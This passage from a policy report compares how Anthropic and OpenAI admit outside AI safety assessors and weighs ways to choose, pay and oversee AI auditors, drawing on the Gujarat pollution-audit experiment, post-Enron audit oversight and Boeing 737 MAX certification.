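OpenAI said the agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord. The agreements probably cover only part of what the accord requires from an outside auditor. The first assessments focus on whether models behave as intended, while the accord also mentions controls on biological and chemical threats. To check all four layers properly, OpenAI would need someone to test those controls too.

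### How the terms compare

| Question | What the yardsticks recommend | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | At least agent monitoring, limits on agents and model behaviour; for Apollo, the whole course of training | Risks, incidents and company practices | Particular claims, tests or training runs |
| What can they see? | The same as senior staff who do similar work | Roughly the same as internal risk teams, except customer data, legal advice and model designs | Some of what researchers see, chosen for each assessment |
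| Whom can they speak to? | Relevant staff, candidly and one to one | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | For Apollo, approved staff, and others only after involving OpenAI; no Slack for any assessor |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously, with extra checks after incidents | Amodei pledged ongoing access | Four months for Apollo; METR begins with one training run |
| How independent are they? | No significant business with the company and no personal financial interest in it | METR takes no payment for its risk assessments | METR takes no payment; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
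| What can they publish? | Detailed findings and evidence, with narrow redactions that they can disclose | Findings without a veto, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in the November report | Apollo's conclusions, with redactions of evidence and limits on using staff interviews |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body | Under the accord, an independent board committee | Under the accord, an independent board committee |

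Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI to the yardsticks on most of these questions, especially on talking to staff. OpenAI does better in one respect, because it admitted four organisations with different skills at the start, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends. Anthropic gave its best terms only to METR, so no other outside assessor there has the access to notice what METR might miss.

Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, acting in a personal capacity, signed the Forum's letter calling for these conditions. Both organisations soon accepted terms from OpenAI that fell short of them. They may reasonably have decided that partial access was better than none. But a developer has little reason to offer more if it knows that assessors will accept less than their stated minimum.

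Even if every condition were met, the public might still see little evidence, because all the proposals allow companies to protect some commercial information. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving a government body a largely unredacted report, which would help because officials could check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. They would limit this to the most serious cases and expect it to be difficult to arrange while assessments are voluntary. Chemical weapons inspectors working under managed access also have to respect business secrets, but they report to an international body that the inspected company does not control.

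Anthropic compares its arrangement with the bank examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. American regulators keep examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, and a bank cannot remove them for writing an unfavorable report. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, so Anthropic can't punish it by withholding a fee. Under a voluntary arrangement, though, Anthropic could decline to renew METR's access.

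### What Google, Meta and xAI have done

Google, Meta and xAI have all signed the White House Accord, and Google and Meta joined the December meeting that set its dates. The White House listed SpaceX, rather than xAI, among those present. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft spoke in favour of embedded evaluators in September. By late September, Charnock and colleagues counted only Anthropic and OpenAI as committed to hosting such evaluators.

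Google and Meta have taken part in a less demanding arrangement. Together with Anthropic and OpenAI, they answered a detailed questionnaire for METR's *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026, which covered what their models could do, how they used AI internally and how they monitored it. They also gave METR some non-public information and let it publish without their approval, although METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. xAI has given METR access to its models for other work.

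A questionnaire can reveal a lot if companies answer honestly, but METR could not check the answers as closely as it could from inside a company. Under the accord's timetable, all three companies should have an external auditor by the end of 2026. They could give the auditor access like METR's at Anthropic, or have it read only the documents they send.

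## Who should choose, pay and oversee the auditor?

Under the Illinois law and the White House Accord, an AI developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Most companies do the same when they need someone to check their accounts, factories or food. The arrangement costs taxpayers nothing, but it makes the auditor dependent on a customer that a bad report would hurt.

### What an auditor gains from leniency

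An auditor who softens a report to keep a client takes a risk, because someone may find out. Let V be the value of the future business the client could take away, and p the extra chance of losing that business after an honest bad report. Let q be the chance that someone catches a softened report, and L the auditor's loss in fines, lawsuits and reputation if that happens. A purely selfish auditor softens the report when

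p × V > q × L

Suppose an audit firm expects $3 million of future profit from a developer, and an honest but harsh report would raise the chance of losing the developer as a client by 50 percentage points. That report would cost the firm $1.5 million on average. If a softened report has a 5% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the firm $10 million, the expected penalty is only $500,000. The firm would therefore be $1 million better off, on average, if it softened the report.

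A government can reduce p by taking the choice of auditor away from the company, and raise q by checking auditors' work. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected penalty in this example rises to $2 million, which makes honesty more profitable for the auditor. Many auditors also care about doing their job properly, so the formula describes the pressure on them better than it predicts how any one of them will act.

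### The experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on these remedies comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, a court order had required Gujarat's most polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator and had to renew it every two years. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

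Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers had randomly chosen 233 of them for a reformed system, and the other 240 kept the old one. The reform had four parts:

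- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

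Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered re-checks at plants in the old system, which let them compare the two systems. The legal limit for dust from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, while the re-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where an invented number would pass without looking suspiciously low.

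| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors wrongly reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) | 0.30 | 0.09 |

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants in the reformed system than at those in the old one, so the reform did more than attract more honest auditors. These firms became much more accurate when their incentives changed, even if, as some psychologists had argued, auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client.

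About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system accounted for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings shrank it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

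The dirtiest plants improved most under honest audits because they expected serious punishment. When the regulator's inspectors found a plant polluting at up to 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases. It did so in more than 70% of cases when pollution was above ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a bundle, so nobody knows how much each part contributed. They had too few plants to test the parts separately, and some parts would probably not work alone. Central payment, for example, would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. There are hints about two parts. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, but all the auditors in the reformed system switched at the same time, so something else might have caused the jump. Auditors in the old system also seemed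 to report more accurately after a recent re-check.

The researchers tentatively estimated the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300. They warned that the effects might fade over a longer period if auditors and re-checkers began to collude.

An AI audit would be harder to re-check than an engineer's measurement of a chimney, because two competent teams might disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer. Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore work only for the parts of an audit with a clear answer, such as whether a company ran a test it promised to run. Assigning auditors independently and paying them centrally would transfer more easily to AI, because neither depends on a clear answer.

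### Financial auditors after Enron

The United States tried a different remedy. It left companies to choose and pay their financial auditors but created a public body to check the auditors' work.

Before 2002, American accounting firms largely supervised themselves through peer review, in which one firm examined another's quality controls. A firm that expected a rival to review it in turn had little reason to be harsh. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which paid it $25 million for the audit in 2000 and $27 million for other work. Enron had hidden large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Around the turn of the year, Andersen announced that it had passed a peer review by Deloitte & Touche, another of the largest firms.

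Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB, which Brundage and colleagues consider a model for AI, decides who may audit listed companies, and investigates and fines auditors. The SEC appoints its members, and fees on listed companies help pay for it. The act also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former SEC chairmen also wanted to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

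PCAOB inspections seem to have made auditors tougher. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2015) studied audits of the procedures that companies use to prevent errors in their accounts. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits, the firm later told more of its clients that their procedures had serious weaknesses. Those clients did have weaknesses, so the auditors were not just failing more companies to protect themselves. The auditors' fees also rose.

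More frequent inspection may help too. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms every three years. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* compares the two groups, leaving out the four largest firms. Its evidence suggests that clients of firms inspected yearly may get better audits but also pay significantly more for them.

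Competition for clients would not have produced these improvements by itself. DeFond and Lennox point out that an audit firm may resist fixing its faults because clients are more likely to dismiss an auditor that charges higher fees or issues more critical opinions. They also cite earlier research that found little evidence of American companies leaving auditors with bad inspection reports. An AI developer might likewise keep an auditor with a poor record if customers and investors didn't object.

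Auditors also work harder when they know someone will check their work. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, studied the inspections large audit firms carry out on their own staff. These inspections are often predictable, and teams concentrate on the audits the firm will examine. That seems to improve those audits, but not necessarily the rest. Re-checks of AI audits should therefore be hard to predict, like the re-checks in Gujarat.

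None of these studies shows what would happen if someone other than the client chose the auditor, because American lawmakers have never tried it. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

A regulator with too few specialists can ask a company's own employees to do some of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this under a programme that Congress mandated, according to Good Morning America. Boeing pays these employees, called authorized representatives, but they check designs on the FAA's behalf. This saves the agency money and uses people who know the aircraft well.

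The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

An investigation by the House Transportation Committee found that authorized representatives had failed to pass on important information. Business Jet Traveler reports that in some cases a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately. Boeing also failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have brought more scrutiny from the FAA and more training for pilots.

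Federal guidelines assumed that a pilot would react to an MCAS fault within four seconds. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten. Boeing didn't share this result with the FAA or its customers, and no rule required it to. The committee called the omission inexcusable and said it was a strong argument for requiring disclosure.

Having more independent staff would not have solved everything. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

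The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, according to the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), and not everyone accepted its view of the system. FAA head Stephen Dickson had told the committee in December 2019 that certification was not broken, though he conceded that it could improve, according to Good Morning America. Flying had also become very safe during decades of delegated checking. The crashes are better evidence of how delegation can fail than of how often it fails.

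An AI regulator might want to use the same arrangement, since developers employ most of the people who understand their newest models. The White House Accord already relies on each company's internal team for much of the checking. If a regulator used such a team, the team's members would need a way to contact officials directly and protection from dismissal. After OpenAI dismissed researchers who said they lost their jobs over contact with outside assessors, few employees would want to rely on the company's goodwill.

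### Who assesses AI developers, and who funds them

Few groups outside government have much experience testing frontier models. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes them as small and mostly non-profit. It names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which OpenAI later chose as assessors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem was money, because nobody had settled who would pay for the work.

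METR relies mainly on donations. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that it received about $17 million that year through the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large projects. A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models.

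This independence is expensive to maintain. Elizabeth Barnes explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR needs people who understand current safety research well enough to question a developer's arguments. Such people could often work for the developers instead, so METR has to compete with some of the world's richest companies for staff. Donors may not want to pay for that indefinitely, especially if audits become legally required for companies that could easily afford them.

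Transluce has different rules. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves. The policy allows paid evaluations if Transluce discloses them, though it had not done any when it last updated the policy.

Publishing these figures is good practice because it lets readers judge the conflict for themselves. Transluce assesses OpenAI while receiving much more money from people who work for OpenAI's main rival, so a critic might suspect it of being too harsh on OpenAI as easily as too lenient. There is no evidence here that the donations have affected its findings.

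Commercial firms such as Accenture's Faculty are also entering the market. They can grow faster than charities because clients pay them. But a consulting firm that earns money by helping businesses adopt AI may want to stay on good terms with developers for reasons unrelated to the audit.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that most of the non-profits are less independent than they look. He examined the AI Evaluator Forum, whose twelve members include METR and Transluce. He says many of them grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its donations and has funded a lot of work on AI risk. He also found people moving between the organisations. One METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of Guidelight, another Forum member, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

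*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. It argues that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator must disclose if a competitor owns part of it, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator.

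Most of these gaps would be easy to close. A rule could require evaluators to report job offers and ban them from joining a developer for a year after assessing it. But Bak-Coleman goes too far when he calls the evaluations "clearly captured". Shared donors and colleagues create opportunities for bias, but he would need to show that some findings were wrong or missing as a result. Donors who fear an AI disaster might also prefer alarming reports to reassuring ones. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have attacked evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism.

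Bak-Coleman's hardest point to answer is that an evaluator that writes a harsh report may not be given access again. AEF-1 cannot prevent this. In the formula above, V includes access as well as money, so even an unpaid assessor has something to lose. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. An embedded assessor could meet the financial part of that test but still struggle with the operational part, because its daily work requires the company's permission.

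### Rival ways to appoint an AI auditor

The simplest option is to let developers keep choosing their auditors. This suits the accord's short deadline for hiring auditors, and the companies probably know which assessors are competent. A law can exclude the worst conflicts of interest, as California's AB 1405 does by barring auditors from evaluating their own earlier work. But a developer could still choose the more lenient of two auditors who both meet the rules. It could also decide what the auditor examines, as OpenAI partly did by assigning each assessor particular claims, tests or training runs.

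A second option is accreditation, in which a recognised body approves auditors and the developer picks one of them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues for clearer standards and, where appropriate, accreditation. To fill the gaps in the White House Accord, she wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent reviews of auditors' work, and reports that state what the auditor did not examine. She adds that neither technical experts nor traditional auditors are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

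The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments. Requiring accreditation would bring her firm business and might exclude small non-profits that know more about AI but can't afford the paperwork. Another commentary, from the audit firm A-LIGN, makes a similar argument. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) says a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't".

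The auditors are right about undercutting, even though they would profit from preventing it. In Gujarat, the going price for an audit was too low to cover the cost of the measurements. But false reports were common there even though the regulator had certified every auditor. Accreditation can show that an auditor is competent, but it doesn't remove the reward for pleasing a client unless the accrediting body regularly checks reports and withdraws approval from auditors who soften their findings.

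The third option is for a public body to assign the auditor. This would remove much of the auditor's incentive to be lenient, but AI has too few assessors for a lottery like the one in Gujarat. If only three groups can test whether a model might help with a biological weapon, and one works closely with a rival developer, a random draw is almost pointless. The public body could instead choose the most suitable group and let the developer object for specific reasons, such as a conflict of interest or poor security.

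Assignments should probably last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest that periods longer than one year may work better when an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. An AI assessor has to learn the company's computer systems, training methods and internal rules, and the company would have to help explain them again to each new team. A fixed term would also stop a developer from dismissing an assessor after the first bad report.

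Public assignment has its own risks. Officials might exclude competent assessors because of the assessors' donors or political views, a realistic danger when critics are already attacking evaluators for their ties. Officials might also defer to a powerful company, as FAA managers did with Boeing. Publishing the reasons for each choice would help outsiders notice either problem.

The fourth proposal, a levy, addresses who pays for audits and could be combined with any method of choosing the auditor. Suppose eight developers have combined revenue of $150 billion, each needs a $3 million audit, and re-checks add 20%. The total would be $28.8 million a year, or about 0.02% of revenue. A levy in proportion to revenue would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue about $96,000. If all eight paid equal shares instead, it would pay $3.6 million, or 0.7% of its revenue.

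| Method | Cost | Expertise | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | Lowest for government; companies may shop for cheap audits | Developers can hire the assessors they know to be competent | Weak, because the developer controls future work and access |
| Developer chooses from an accredited pool | Fees for accreditation, which burden small assessors most | Sets a minimum, but may favour traditional audit firms over AI specialists | Somewhat better if the accrediting body checks reports |
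| Public body assigns | Needs expert officials and time for new assessors to learn | Good if officials can match assessors to risks; few assessors to choose from | Strongest against pressure from developers, but open to political pressure |
| Levy pays the auditor | Small beside large developers' revenue; needs a law | Could fund training and competitive salaries | Removes dependence on fees, but not on access |

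A levy could also reduce non-profits' dependence on donors. But a company could still refuse to admit an auditor, so the law would have to give the assigned auditor a right to see the necessary records and models. American governments could adopt powers like the European Commission's and use them for routine audits as well as urgent investigations.

Public assignment with levy funding is the most independent of these arrangements and the closest to what worked in Gujarat. Because there are so few assessors, a government would probably have to introduce it gradually. At first, a public body could approve or reject the auditor each developer proposes and bar the developer from replacing that auditor before a fixed term ends. A levy could pay for training and surprise re-checks. As more groups became qualified, the public body could begin to choose the auditors itself.

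Those who re-check audits should not compete for the same work. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the readings were not allowed to audit the plants in the experiment, so they could not win work by discrediting the original auditor or by showing that they would be more lenient. A government institute that tests models but sells no audits, such as the UK AI Security Institute, could re-check audits of AI developers.
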